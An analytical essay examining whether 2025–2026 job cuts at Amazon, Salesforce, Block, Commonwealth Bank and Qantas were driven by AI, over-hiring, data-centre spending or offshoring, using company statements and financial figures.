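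On 28 October Amazon announced that it would cut about 14,000 corporate roles. Beth Galetti, the head of human resources, explained the decision in a letter to employees. CRN's *Amazon Confirms 14,000 Layoffs; Says 'AI' Innovation Reason For 'Reducing Roles'* quotes her as calling AI "the most transformative technology we've seen since the internet". According to Tom's Guide's *Amazon cutting 14,000 jobs as it 'innovates much faster' with AI*, Galetti anticipated the question of why a company that was "performing well" would cut jobs, and answered it by pointing to a fast-changing world and to AI. WYSU's *Amazon lays off thousands of corporate workers* (2025) quotes her other aims, which were to reduce bureaucracy, have fewer layers of management and put more into the company's "biggest bets" by "shifting resources".

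Two days later, an analyst asked Jassy about headcount on an earnings call. He replied that the cuts were "not really financially driven" and "not even really AI-driven, not right now, at least", according to Axios' *Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI* (2025). "It's culture," he said, adding that a company that grows as fast as Amazon did ends up with more people and layers. Fortune (2025) reported that the cuts mostly affected middle managers, which fits this explanation.

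In late January 2026 Amazon announced about 16,000 more cuts. In her memo (Amazon, 2026), Galetti described them as completing October's work to cut layers, increase ownership and remove bureaucracy, which some teams had not finished in the autumn. She did not mention AI, and she wrote that broad reductions every few months were "not our plan". The two rounds came to about 30,000 jobs, or nearly 9% of corporate staff in three months if the first 14,000 were about 4%, as WYSU's figure implies.

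Amazon made smaller cuts later in the year:

- In July it cut jobs in its own artificial general intelligence group, without confirming how many, according to KIRO 7's *Amazon announces layoffs in artificial general intelligence group* (2026).
- In October it cut hundreds of jobs in its retail business. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon confirms job cuts impacting hundreds of employees in retail unit*, lists customer service, support for sellers and retail engineering among the teams affected.
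- On 1 December it cut fewer than 1,000 jobs in teams linked to books, Kindle, Amazon Business and human resources, according to a Reuters report cited in EconoTimes' *Amazon Confirms Corporate Job Cuts During AWS re:Invent* (2026). A spokesperson described them as a "relatively small number of roles" in KIRO 7's *Amazon lays off hundreds of corporate employees* (2026). Grace L. (2026), in *Amazon Layoffs Hit Hundreds as Company Says AI Isn't to Blame*, reports that Amazon again denied AI was the reason.

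An outsider looking for jobs that AI had actually replaced would start with the October 2026 round. Jassy had written in his memo that Amazon had rebuilt its customer service chatbot with generative AI, and that nearly half a million sellers were using its AI tools to create product pages. Both tools could reduce the work of the teams Amazon later cut. Checking whether they did would require the number of enquiries that reached human staff before and after these changes. The July cuts are harder to explain as AI replacing routine work, because they affected people building AI.

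### Cutting payroll to pay for data centres

AI can also cause a job cut without doing any of the employee's work. A company that wants to offer AI services has to pay for chips and buildings before customers pay for the services. If investors object to the falling cash balance, managers can cut payroll to offset some of the spending. The company would have kept those employees without AI, but their tasks haven't been automated, so their colleagues must take on the work or the company must stop doing it. Atlassian gave AI spending as the reason for its March 2026 cuts.

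Galetti's phrase about "shifting resources" to Amazon's "biggest bets" fits this explanation. So does WYSU's report that investors were pressing Amazon hard to tighten its finances while it spent heavily on AI. Jassy's remark that the cuts were not really financial is harder to reconcile with this explanation, although he may only have meant that Amazon was not short of money.

Payroll cuts could have paid for only a small part of Amazon's spending on data centres and equipment, which runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. If a corporate employee costs Amazon $200,000 a year in pay, shares and benefits, cutting 30,000 jobs saves $6 billion a year, enough to cover 6% of $100 billion in spending. If each employee costs $300,000, the savings cover 9%. Redundancy pay reduces the savings in the first year, and most US staff in the January round also had 90 days to look for another job inside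 the company.

The savings are larger relative to Amazon's profit. CRN's *Amazon CEO Explains Layoffs, Buying 'A Lot Of Nvidia,' AI Chip Innovation* reports operating income of $17.4 billion for the third quarter of 2025. At that rate, $6 billion in savings would raise annual operating income by about 9%, which is enough for investors to notice.

A company can still run short of cash while reporting high operating income. Amazon pays for a data centre while building it but records the cost over the years it uses it. The spending therefore reduces free cash flow, the cash left from running the business after buying buildings and equipment, before it reduces operating income. If Amazon's free cash flow fell while cash from its operations grew, the cause would be capital spending, and managers would have a reason to save on payroll even in a very profitable quarter. That pattern would make the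 funding explanation more credible but wouldn't prove it, because a company with too many layers of managers would want to remove them anyway.

The kinds of jobs Amazon cut are another clue to its reasons. If AI replaced people, most of the losses should be in teams whose work the tools now do, and those teams should keep up their output. If Amazon was raising money, it would cut whatever it valued least, including work that no AI system can do, and some projects would stop. The loss of middle managers in October 2025 fits Jassy's account better than either of these explanations. The 2026 cuts are too varied and too poorly documented to show which explanation is right.

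The distinction matters for forecasts because job cuts that pay for data centres could stop if the spending slows, even while the technology improves. Such cuts reflect how much a company is spending and provide very little evidence of what its AI can do.

### Different explanations for different audiences

Salesforce's statements about AI and jobs varied with the audience. *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff on why AI agents won't lead to mass unemployment* (Kahn, 2025) reports a July 2025 interview in which Benioff argued that agents make people more productive but are not reliable enough to automate jobs fully. A month later, on the podcast, whose listeners included possible customers, he said he needed 4,000 fewer people. In February 2026, when Salesforce was answering critics who called its product unreliable, a spokesperson said that the company "did not replace 4,000 roles with AI".

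Much of this is compatible. Agents can cut the need for support staff at one company without causing mass unemployment, and a company can reduce a team by 4,000 without laying off 4,000 people. But the spokesperson's denial that AI replaced the roles contradicts Benioff's reason for needing fewer people. It is also hard to reconcile with Salesforce's later article about its redeployed engineers, in which an executive, Sanjeev Balakrishnan, says their work changed because the company had adopted its own product "so effectively". Salesforce gives its mildest description in its annual report, where a false statement carries the most legal risk, writing that automation lets support engineers "augment and scale their time".

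Amazon's statements varied less. Jassy's memo was partly an appeal to employees to learn and use AI, and its warning about smaller teams gave them a reason to do so. Galetti had to justify job losses to the people losing them. Jassy later told investors that AI wasn't yet saving labour, though many of them would probably have welcomed news that it was. His denial deserves some extra weight because it gave up an easy advantage, but it isn't conclusive, since Amazon also had reasons to play AI down, such as avoiding anger from its remaining staff and from politicians. *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it* (Rogelberg, 2026) notes that researchers at the Yale Budget Lab found no large disruption from AI across the US labour market. That makes Amazon's denial somewhat more plausible, but national data can't show why one company cut 30,000 jobs.

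The best defence of both companies is that job cuts can have several causes at once. Amazon may have had surplus staff because it hired too many managers while it was growing fast, and may have chosen to cut jobs when it did because it saw that AI tools let small teams do more. Jassy's wording allows for this, since he said only that the October cuts were not "really" about AI and "not right now", while his June forecast covered several years. Amazon can therefore deny that AI caused the 2025 cuts and still expect it to cause later ones.

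Salesforce can make a similar case. The 4,000 support jobs Benioff described and the 133 jobs in the August notices were cut a year apart and largely from different teams, so leaving AI out of the notices does not contradict what he said about support. Outside New York, employers have usually not had to mention AI in layoff notices, so its absence from Salesforce's notices is very weak evidence that AI played no part.

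But if AI was only one of several causes, as this defence holds, it does not account for all 4,000 job cuts at Salesforce, and Amazon's 30,000 cuts are not clear evidence that the decline Jassy predicted has begun. Salesforce could help clarify AI's share by publishing how many support staff it dismissed and how many cases of each kind its remaining engineers handle. Amazon would need to show which teams lost people, what AI tools those teams were using at the time, and whether it had planned the cuts before adopting the tools.

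## Block's cut of more than 40% of its staff and its later accounts

Jack Dorsey linked his job cuts to AI more explicitly than Benioff or Jassy did. Dorsey runs Block, which owns Square, a payments service, and Cash App, a consumer app for payments, banking and loans. On 26 February 2026 he announced that Block would shrink from more than 10,000 employees to just under 6,000. Block has reported strong results since, which many readers will take as proof that he was right about AI.

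### What Dorsey claimed

Dorsey told staff that the business was strong and that Block was not cutting jobs "because we're in trouble". He wrote that a much smaller team using the tools Block was building "can do more and do it better", as quoted in The Irish Times. Angelo (2026) reported in *Block CEO Jack Dorsey lays off nearly half of his staff* that Dorsey also predicted most companies would make similar cuts within a year, which means by February 2027.

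His wording mixes jobs AI had already made unnecessary with jobs Block expected it to, since the team "can" already do more but Block was still building the tools. The way Block chose the number suggests that much of the cut was based on what it expected AI to do. In April, Fortune (2026) reported that Dorsey and other leaders had asked how few people Block needed to comply with its regulators, and how few to keep its promises to investors while rebuilding the company around AI. They then considered how many people they would need if they were founding Block today with the latest AI tools, and settled on a cut of 40%. They kept some spare staff in case they had made mistakes, "which we did", Dorsey said. The number was an estimate by Block's leaders, and it doesn't establish that AI was already doing the work of 4,000 people.

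Block used blander language in its SEC filing. According to the text on Boardroom Alpha, the plan was meant to "better align our organizational structure with our operating model and strategic priorities". This wording is consistent with Dorsey's account, because the operating model could be built on AI, but it would also fit almost any reorganisation.

Dorsey has since put more weight on management as a reason for the cuts. Qué!'s *Jack Dorsey despidos* (2026) reports that in December he attributed them to a chain of command that slowed the flow of information and to a model with fewer managers. He had already argued for flatter teams in February, so this is more a change of emphasis than a new explanation. But Jassy gave much the same reason for Amazon's cuts while denying that they were really about AI.

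Block's shares rose more than 24% in after-hours trading, according to TechSpot. Investors could have reacted that way to the prospect of lower costs without believing the AI claim. Block now expects the restructuring to save $800 million to $900 million a year, and Fortune put the company's value at $41 billion in April. If the announcement raised the share price by a fifth, it accounted for roughly $7 billion of that value, or about eight years of the savings before tax. Whale Alert's *Jack Dorsey’s Block slashes 40% of workforce in AI-driven restructuring* (2026) notes that Block also raised its profit outlook the same day, so the price rise doesn't measure the reaction to the cut alone. Investors also don't always reward companies that link job cuts to AI.

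### The over-hiring explanation

Tech Brew's *The headcount hard reset* (2026) reported that some people saw the cut as a prime example of AI washing, which here means blaming AI for a decision that had other causes. They thought Block was correcting its mistake of hiring far too many people during the pandemic.

Much in Block's headcount history supports the critics. The figures below come from company counts and interviews with Block's executives.

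| Date | Employees | Gross profit per employee | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A few thousand | About $500,000 | Rapid hiring followed |
| Late 2023 | About 13,000 | Still about $500,000 | Dorsey capped headcount at 12,000 |
| End of 2024 | 11,372 | About $750,000 | Block had cut about 1,000 jobs in January |
| End of 2025 | 10,205 | About $1 million | Block had cut 931 jobs in March |
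| After the 2026 cut | Just under 6,000 (planned) | About $2 million (target) | Block cut more than 4,000 jobs |

In 2023 Dorsey wrote that the company's growth had "far outpaced the growth of our business and revenue" (Lacy J, 2026, *Twitter Co-Founder Jack Dorsey Said Repeat Layoffs Would Hurt Trust*). Over the next two years Block shed more than a fifth of its staff, and Dorsey did not credit AI. In a March 2025 email about job cuts, he said that none of them were aimed at "replacing folks with AI" (PYMNTS, *Block Cuts 8% of Staff Citing ‘Strategy’ and ‘Performance’ Issues*). That denial makes his 2026 claim somewhat more believable, because he had not been in the habit of blaming AI, but it also shows that Block was already shrinking for other reasons.

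Some of the 4,000 jobs would probably have gone anyway. Less than three weeks before the announcement, Fortune (2026) reported that up to 10% of Block's staff, or about 1,000 people, were at risk through annual performance reviews. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) adds that Block had been restructuring since 2024 while its share price lagged. An estimate of AI's effect should therefore start from 3,000 jobs at most, unless the reviews would have removed far fewer people than Fortune's report suggested.

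Dorsey replied that blaming over-hiring alone "misses all the complexity", since Block had also expanded into lending, banking and instalment payments. Amrita Ahuja, the chief financial officer, told Fortune (2026) in March that sceptics should "look at the data" on gross profit per employee. That figure stayed at about $500,000 while Block grew to 13,000 people, and had doubled by 2025.

Her figures do show that, by the standard of 2019, Block was no longer overstaffed in 2025. If it had still needed one employee for every $500,000 of gross profit, it would have needed about 20,700 people, twice as many as it had. But 2019 may be too easy a standard, because a payments company can often serve many more customers without hiring in proportion. Gross profit per employee would also have risen after 2023 if Block had simply been getting rid of people it didn't need. In November 2025, before the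 AI cut, Block (2025) told investors that a "key driver" of its improved margins since 2022 was functionalisation, an ordinary reorganisation that grouped staff by function, such as engineering, across the whole company.

### The accounts to September 2026

Block's results beat its own forecasts throughout the year. Block (2026) raised its forecast for 2026 gross profit growth to 19% in May, and to 22% by November. In the third quarter, gross profit rose 22% from a year earlier to $3.24 billion, and adjusted operating income rose 92% to $923 million. 品傳媒's *Block第三季比特幣毛利年減5成 Cash App降費拖累、全年財測上調* (2026) takes these figures from the shareholder letter Block filed with the SEC.

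Adjusted operating income leaves out some large costs. Block had recorded $495 million in restructuring charges by the end of September, close to the top of its February estimate. If it saves as much as it expects, it would recover that sum in about seven months. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) reports that Block also took $435 million in charges in the third quarter, most of them for legal matters. A $230 million gain on Block's bitcoin holdings offset about half of those charges.

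Block's legal settlements are little help in judging the job cuts. The company agreed in principle to pay $764 million to settle charges under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block Surges 16% on Earnings Beat and Raised Outlook* (2026). It also agreed to pay $442.5 million to settle a class action by investors who had bought its shares between February 2020 and August 2024, according to secwatch.observer's *Block agrees to pay $442.5M to settle federal securities class action* (2026). The smaller staff can't have caused the investors' case, at least, because that case concerns events long before the cut.

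Loan losses matter more because they are part of the same growth that raised gross profit. Block's losses on transactions, loans and consumer receivables rose 65.6% to $601.7 million (Shaju and Srivastava, 2026, *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth*). Block deducts these losses after calculating gross profit, so subtracting them and adjusted operating income from gross profit leaves its other operating costs, which include pay.

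| Third quarter, $ million | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross profit | 2,660 | 3,240 | +580 |
| Transaction, loan and receivable losses | 363 | 602 | +239 |
| Other adjusted operating costs | 1,817 | 1,715 | −102 |
| Adjusted operating income | 480 | 923 | +443 |

Gross profit after these losses rose by about 15%, which is good but less striking than 22%. Lower operating costs accounted for only $102 million (23%) of the $443 million improvement in profit, and the rest came from Block earning more.

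The fall in other costs is surprisingly small for a company that had cut more than 40% of its staff. Savings of $800 million to $900 million a year are $200 million to $225 million a quarter, about twice the fall. Either some of the savings had not yet taken effect, or Block was spending another $100 million or so a quarter on something else. That money could have gone to marketing, higher pay for the remaining staff or computing for the AI tools. If it went to computing, the net saving from replacing people with AI is smaller than the figure Block gives.

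Block's product development spending fell 11% to $636 million. 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026) takes this fall, alongside rising gross profit, as a sign that AI and automation are making up for the staff cuts. The fall doesn't establish that, because spending would also fall if Block had cancelled projects. The fair baseline for the 11% figure is the third quarter of 2025, when Google's finance pages show research and development expenses of $711 million. Against the $1.04 billion shown for the first quarter of 2026, the fall would be 39%, but that quarter probably included much of the severance pay.

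### Why gross profit per employee doubled

Ahuja's preferred measure, gross profit per employee, was bound to rise sharply after the cut. If staff fall from 10,000 to 6,000 and gross profit rises 22%, gross profit per employee becomes 2.03 times what it was (1.22 ÷ 0.6). The smaller headcount alone would raise it 67%, and the growth in gross profit alone would raise it 22%.

Those two percentages don't add up to the total rise of 103%, because the effects multiply. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, so each cause gets a definite share:

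ln(2.03) = ln(1 ÷ 0.6) + ln(1.22)

0.71 = 0.51 + 0.20

The smaller headcount therefore accounts for 0.51 of 0.71, or 72% of the rise.

Block's own figures lead to almost the same result. It had 10,205 employees at the end of 2025, according to the filing summarised in BingX's *Block to cut 4,000+ jobs for AI-era pivot; shares jump over 20%*, and its gross profit that year was $10.36 billion, or about $1.02 million per employee. With 6,000 employees and the $12.63 billion it now forecasts for 2026, gross profit per employee would be about $2.1 million. The lower headcount accounts for 73% of that increase. The 6,000 figure comes from Block's February plan, and any further cuts would raise both gross profit per employee and headcount's share of the increase.

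The same calculation applies to 2025, the year before the cut and part of the record Ahuja offered to sceptics. Gross profit rose 17% that year while headcount fell 10%, from 11,372 according to Morningstar. About 40% of the rise in gross profit per employee came from having fewer staff, and Dorsey had said that the year's main round of cuts was not about replacing people with AI.

Block's accounts would show lower headcount and intact gross profit whether an AI system had taken over the work of 4,000 people, the 4,000 had been surplus, or they had been working on products that would only have made money in 2028. To tell these cases apart, we would need to know what gross profit would have been if Block had kept its staff.

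### Lending growth that began before the cut

Block's gross profit was already growing fast. It rose 18% to $2.66 billion in the third quarter of 2025, as Digital Transactions reported, and growth had been speeding up during that year. If growth had stayed at 18%, gross profit would have reached $3.14 billion in the third quarter of 2026, $100 million less than Block earned. The cut and the AI tools together might account for that difference, but a good year for consumer spending might also account for it.

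Cash App supplied about three-quarters of the increase in gross profit, and lending drove much of its growth. The value of new consumer loans rose 40% to $19 billion, and Afterpay's instalment loans for past purchases more than tripled. The growth in lending also began before the cut. According to VectorShift's summary of the third quarter of 2025, new loans from Cash App Borrow, which makes small, short-term loans, grew 134% in a year.

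A lender can expand like this with few extra staff if it has the money to lend and is willing to take the risk. It can approve more applicants, raise their limits or offer loans in more places within the app. Software makes most of these decisions, and did so before Block had coding agents. Better models may well have helped Block choose borrowers, but that would mean AI improved a product, not that it did the work of dismissed staff.

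Lending also makes early results look better, because Block earns fees as it lends, while some borrowers fail to repay only later. Block makes an allowance for expected losses, but this is an estimate that could prove too low in a recession. Ahuja told Reuters that repayment on Borrow remained strong. If she is right, most of the profit will last. Otherwise, the 2026 results will look worse in hindsight, again for reasons that have little to do with headcount.

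Pricing also affected the figures. Gross profit from Block's bitcoin business halved to $52 million, which the company attributed mainly to lowering some Cash App fees. Without that fall, total gross profit would have grown by about 24%. Crediting AI with all of the rise elsewhere is as unreasonable as blaming the job cuts for the drop in bitcoin profit.

### Whether so deep a cut harmed the business

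Block's results do show that a company can lose 40% of its staff in a few months without quick and visible damage to its business. Cash App had 60 million monthly users in September, 4% more than a year earlier. Square's gross profit grew 14%, and that growth did not come from Cash App's consumer loans. In the second quarter, Square's US payment volume grew 10%, its fastest growth since 2023, according to EMARKETER's *Block views Neighborhoods as its next growth driver, per Q2 2026 earnings*. Block also forecasts gross profit growth of at least 15% in 2027. More than a few of the 4,000 people were evidently not essential to the daily running of the company.

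That counts in Dorsey's favour whether AI replaced those people or Block had never needed them. But it is still early, because Block finished the restructuring in the second quarter and the third was the first full quarter after it. Merchants who rely on Square for their tills don't leave after one bad call to customer support, and the absence of a product that Block failed to start in 2026 won't show for a year or two.

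Gross profit is also a poor guide to quality of service. It could keep growing while customers waited longer for help, the app failed more often, or Block quietly rehired some of the people it had dismissed. Checking for these problems would require outage logs, complaint numbers and job postings from before and after February. Dorsey's admission that the company made mistakes in its calculations suggests that it cut some jobs it needed, but doesn't show how many or how it corrected the mistakes. Some complaints about Block would not be evidence against the cut. *Jack Dorsey’s Block settles Cash App fraud claims with 46 states* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Block agreed in July to pay $45 million to 46 states over how Cash App handled fraud, but a settlement that large usually concerns conduct from earlier years.

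A delayed failure could do the most harm in compliance. Under the proposed money-laundering settlement, prosecutors would defer the charges for three years if Block keeps to the terms. Block would therefore have to run its controls well with far fewer employees until about the end of 2029. Its leaders asked how few people they needed to satisfy regulators, but only an examination or another investigation will show whether their answer was right.

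In August, Dorsey said that AI was helping Block develop and ship products more quickly despite the cuts, and that other businesses could copy the approach (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*). Release dates and the number of people on each product would help test the claim about speed. Dorsey also has more to gain from the claim than he did in February. Block has launched Builderlab, which sells its internal AI tools to other companies, and like Salesforce it can now use its own workforce to advertise them. It expects its first revenue directly from AI tools in the fourth quarter of 2026.

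### The cuts of November 2026

On 4 November, the day after it published those results, Block told some employees in Cash App and Square that it was eliminating their roles. It has not disclosed how many. Lacy J, citing messages that Business Insider reviewed, reports that the new round covered Customer Operations, Risk Operations, and Learning & Content Operations. Dorsey had justified the size of the February cut by arguing that repeated rounds are "destructive to morale, to focus, and to the trust" of customers and shareholders.

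The internal notice did not mention AI by name, but it referred to "using better tools to handle routine tasks" while employees concentrated on more complex work. This claim is easier to test than Dorsey's February letter because the notice identifies the teams and the kind of work. Block could support it by publishing its tools' case records from before the cut.

The second round could mean that the tools had improved since February and could now do work that Block had kept people for, or that Block found it could raise profit by cutting further, regardless of what the tools could do. Either way, forecasters should treat February's "just under 6,000" as a provisional figure for the workforce Block needed with AI.

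## Commonwealth Bank, Qantas and the question of offshoring in Australia

Outsiders have not seen the records needed to test the claim in Block's November notice. In Australia in 2025, a union challenged a similar claim by Commonwealth Bank, and the bank withdrew its job cuts within weeks. Other large Australian employers have since announced AI programmes together with plans to move work abroad, and their claims are much harder to check.

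### The voice bot and the 45 call-centre jobs

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest lender, said it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI "voice bot" to deal with callers. Broker Daily's *CBA backs down on AI-induced job cuts* (2025) reports that these were half of the 90 job cuts the bank had announced. Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots* cites a statement by the Finance Sector Union, which represents bank staff, that the bank had said the bot reduced calls by 2,000 a week. If so, the bank was claiming that the bot had already replaced some of the staff's work. But The Market Online describes the 2,000 as a reduction the bank expected, which would mean the job cuts were based at least partly on work the bot had not yet replaced.

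Staff told the Finance Sector Union that calls were rising. The union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* says managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones. It also says the bank kept refusing to be open about call volumes, so in August the union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal.

The bank reversed the job cuts on 21 August, four days before the next hearing. It told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that it had not adequately considered "all relevant business considerations" and that "this error meant the roles were not redundant". It apologised to the 45 employees and let them choose between keeping their jobs, moving elsewhere in the bank and leaving with a payout. The commission therefore did not have to rule on the call figures. The bank did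 concede that workloads had increased, according to *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025).

The voice bot may still have worked. Suppose staff were taking 50,000 calls a week, the bot took over 2,000 of them, and customers then began making 3,000 more. Staff would have 51,000 calls to answer, so the bank would still need all its staff even though the bot was saving work. The union says managers admitted they hadn't properly considered that the increase in calls would last for months. That sounds more like a bad forecast of demand than a failed bot, but we would need the bot's records to be sure.

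Even if the bank's figure of 2,000 calls a week was right, it was too small to justify 45 job cuts. If each person works 1,600 hours a year, 45 people work about 1,380 hours a week, or 42 minutes per call. At a more likely ten minutes per call, the bot was doing the work of about 11 people. The true number might be 15, because agents also spend time waiting between calls, but bots usually take the shorter calls, which would lower it. The bank may have had other reasons for thinking it could spare the rest.

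### Why the claim could be tested within weeks

The bank had attributed the cut to one system in one team, and anyone with the call logs could measure the effect. A staff shortage at a call centre also shows almost immediately in longer queues and more overtime, while the effects of losing Block's engineers could take far longer to appear.

Commonwealth Bank announced its cut before the 45 workers had left, so the people who could see the problem were still at work. Benioff described the loss of 4,000 support jobs at Salesforce only after the team had shrunk. At Commonwealth Bank, staff could compare what the bank said with their own shifts, and the union could combine their accounts and take them to a tribunal. The union had an interest in saving the jobs, so its word alone would not have settled the matter. The bank's concession is much stronger evidence than the union's account because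 it embarrassed the bank.

The reversal was also a small concession. The 45 jobs were less than 2% of the bank's contact-centre staff, which Information Age put at 2,400. A company that had cut thousands of jobs would have found it much harder to admit a mistake. The reversal coincided with a government roundtable on economic reform at which unions were pressing for AI regulation, according to The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*. The bank may have wanted the story to end quickly.

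The small numbers also limit what a forecaster can learn about AI from this case. A 2% rise in calls is enough to remove the case for a 2% cut in staff, so the same bot might have made the 45 jobs unnecessary in a quieter year.

### The 850 jobs at Qantas

On 10 November 2026 the airline Qantas announced a multi-year partnership with the consulting firm Accenture that would affect about 850 corporate jobs, or 3% of its Australian workforce. Xinhua's *Qantas says 850 jobs to be affected by outsourcing deal* (2026) reports that Accenture's teams in India will do most of the work, with some remaining in Australia, and that automation and AI will transform the work further "over time". The first changes, due by mid-2027, cover finance, procurement, human resources and marketing, according to Information Age's *Qantas to axe 850 jobs in AI overhaul* (2026). Some of the affected employees may stay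 at Qantas in other roles.

Chief executive Vanessa Hudson justified the plan by citing the "unprecedented" scale and speed of technological change, and said standing still was not an option. Press coverage of the announcement varied. Xinhua put the outsourcing deal in its headline, while CNA's *Qantas to cut 850 jobs* (2026) described the airline as rushing "to keep pace with AI".

Jose and Chen report that the Australian Services Union, which represents the affected staff, accused Qantas of "using AI to launder their cuts to Australian jobs". Qantas replied that it would keep consulting unions and was focused on redeploying and supporting staff, but it did not respond to the charge of AI washing. Uri Gal, a professor at the University of Sydney Business School, told the reporters that the plan looked like conventional outsourcing. He asked why Qantas first needed to transfer the work to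 other employees if AI was making the jobs redundant.

A reasonable answer to Gal's question is that back-office work is often spread across old systems and inconsistent data, and a contractor that does such work for many clients may be better at tidying these up and then automating the work. Qantas said the partnership would modernise its systems, processes and data. But this only explains why AI might come later. By Qantas's own description, people in India will do most of the work first, so at best the jobs are being cut in anticipation of AI. Qantas also had an ordinary reason to save money, since its annual profit had fallen 19.7% to A$1.29 billion and fuel costs were rising.

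Qantas disclosed the offshoring to India in its November announcement, but its earlier statements are harder to defend. In August, Information Age relayed an Australian Financial Review report that Qantas might move up to 1,000 marketing, finance, human resources and other jobs to India under the name "Project iQ". Qantas denied that job losses were planned, and told HR Leader that talks with Accenture were at an early stage and "no decisions have been made". The union says Qantas also told it there was no plan to offshore any jobs. The airline may have decided between August and November, but the leaked report was a better guide to what happened than the company's denial.

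### Offshoring and automation in one contract

Telstra, Australia's largest telecommunications company, formed a joint venture with Accenture in early 2025 to speed up its use of data and AI. Maguire (2026) values the venture at A$700 million over seven years. It was meant to develop AI tools for Telstra's staff, but Telstra has since cut jobs from it and moved some of the work to India, according to Jose and Chen. Telstra has not always blamed AI for its job cuts, and said the more than 500 it announced in 2025 did not result from its greater use of the technology.

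The supermarket chain Coles also made a deal with Accenture in August 2026. Coles confirmed that the deal affected "several hundreds" of corporate roles and said the aim was stronger "technology, digital and specialist capabilities", according to The New Daily's *Coles to offshore hundreds of jobs in Accenture deal* (2026). A company that gets both AI and cheaper staff from one supplier can describe the whole deal as a technology programme.

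Even someone who could read such a contract would have trouble dividing the savings between the two. Suppose 850 employees each cost A$150,000 a year, a contractor charges A$50,000 for each person who does the same work in India, and AI eventually removes 30% of the work. The annual cost falls from A$127.5 million to A$29.75 million, a saving of A$97.75 million. AI's share of that depends on which change comes first:

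| Order of the changes | Saving from offshoring | Saving from AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offshoring, then AI | A$85 million | A$12.75 million | 13% |
| AI, then offshoring | A$59.5 million | A$38.25 million | 39% |

The costs and the 30% are only illustrations, but any figures with a large wage gap would give a similar pattern, because automating work saves less once it has moved to cheaper staff. Qantas plans to move the work first, so the lower share for AI describes its plan better. An executive who wanted to credit AI with more of the savings could use the higher share, and the arithmetic would still be correct.

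How Qantas pays Accenture would help show whether the two companies expect the work to be automated. If the price for a given amount of work falls steeply each year, both probably expect automation. If Accenture charges for each person it assigns, it has little reason to automate the work.

### Telling moved work from automated work

Qantas and Accenture will have the data to answer Gal's question. The most useful figure is the number of people who work on the Qantas account across all countries, including Accenture's staff, because Qantas's own headcount will fall either way.

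| Record | People abroad do the work | AI does the work | Qantas has dropped the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's headcount on the account | Close to the number of jobs lost in Australia | Much lower | Much lower |
| Work completed, such as invoices paid | Steady | Steady or rising | Falling |
| Cases completed without a person | Few | Many | Few |
| Job advertisements abroad for the same tasks | Many | Few, perhaps with more for engineers | Few |

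The records need to cover several years. Suppose 100 people in Sydney pay 50,000 invoices a month. If Accenture has 90 people in India paying the same number in 2027 and still has 85 in 2029, the work has moved to India. If only 30 remain by 2029, Hudson's account will be much more plausible, although ordinary software might explain some of the fall.

Outsiders will probably see only the job advertisements, which are the weakest of these records. A contractor may advertise without naming its client, share one team among several clients, or be replacing people who left. Reports that an employer is hiring abroad are still a useful warning. According to Information Age, Commonwealth Bank was hiring more than 100 software engineers in India earlier in 2025 to replace hundreds of Australian workers it had dismissed a few months before. The bank was hiring fewer people than it had dismissed, so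 some of the Australian jobs may have been eliminated rather than moved, but the hiring shows that it still needed people for part of the work.

National job advertisement figures also don't separate the effects of AI from those of offshoring. The Reserve Bank of Australia said in November 2026 that AI had not yet caused widespread job losses, but that job advertisements were weakening in occupations exposed to AI. Many of the office tasks that AI can do are also easy to send abroad, so more offshoring would reduce advertisements in the same occupations.

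### What consultation lets a union see

Commonwealth Bank's staff could challenge its claim partly because Australian employers usually have to consult staff about major changes. This duty comes from industry awards and from enterprise agreements, which employers negotiate with their workforce. Typically, once an employer has definitely decided on a major change, it must tell the affected staff and their representatives in writing what it will do and what effects it expects, and must consider their response. US rules on layoff notices don't require employers to discuss the changes with staff.

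Employers can generally withhold confidential or commercially sensitive information when they consult a union, and Commonwealth Bank did not volunteer its call volumes. The duty to consult also usually begins only once the employer has made a decision, so Qantas could tell its staff in August that there was nothing to decide yet. About five weeks before Qantas announced its plan, the Australian Services Union had asked a parliamentary committee for more openness about AI changes that employers anticipate, according to McNamara (2026) in *Worker union criticises ‘uncoordinated, employer and developer-centric’ AI rollout*. Consultation concerns the employer's own staff, so it may never cover the contractor's headcount in India.

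The tribunal can penalise poor consultation without deciding whether AI could do the job. Information Age's *Worker on $155k wins unfair dismissal over AI* (2026) describes a Sydney contracts administrator whose employer, the crane company LVL80, made him redundant partly because AI could do some of his tasks. He argued that his work needed commercial judgement and that colleagues were now doing it. The tribunal accepted that LVL80 had redistributed some of his duties but said this was common in redundancies. It awarded him almost A$18,000 because the company had effectively decided to dismiss him before their only meeting, which lasted 30 minutes at most, and because it could have offered him another vacant job. An employer could therefore lose despite having an excellent AI system, or satisfy the tribunal despite making a false claim about AI if it consulted properly.

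For Qantas, the consultation before mid-2027 is the best chance to record how many people now do each task and how much work they complete. Without that baseline, even full access to Accenture's records in 2029 would not show how much AI had changed the work.

### The government's response since November

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a dedicated AI regulator and mandatory protections on the same day as the Qantas cuts. He was responding to an OpenAI agent's breach of a government website, not to offshoring. The Australian Council of Trade Unions said in *Unions strongly welcome PM’s AI safety regulator and regulation* that the Qantas cuts and earlier ones at NAB, ANZ and Canva made the action more urgent. Asked about Qantas, Albanese called AI "an enormous opportunity and a major economic issue". A government spokesperson added that employers should train workers to use AI.

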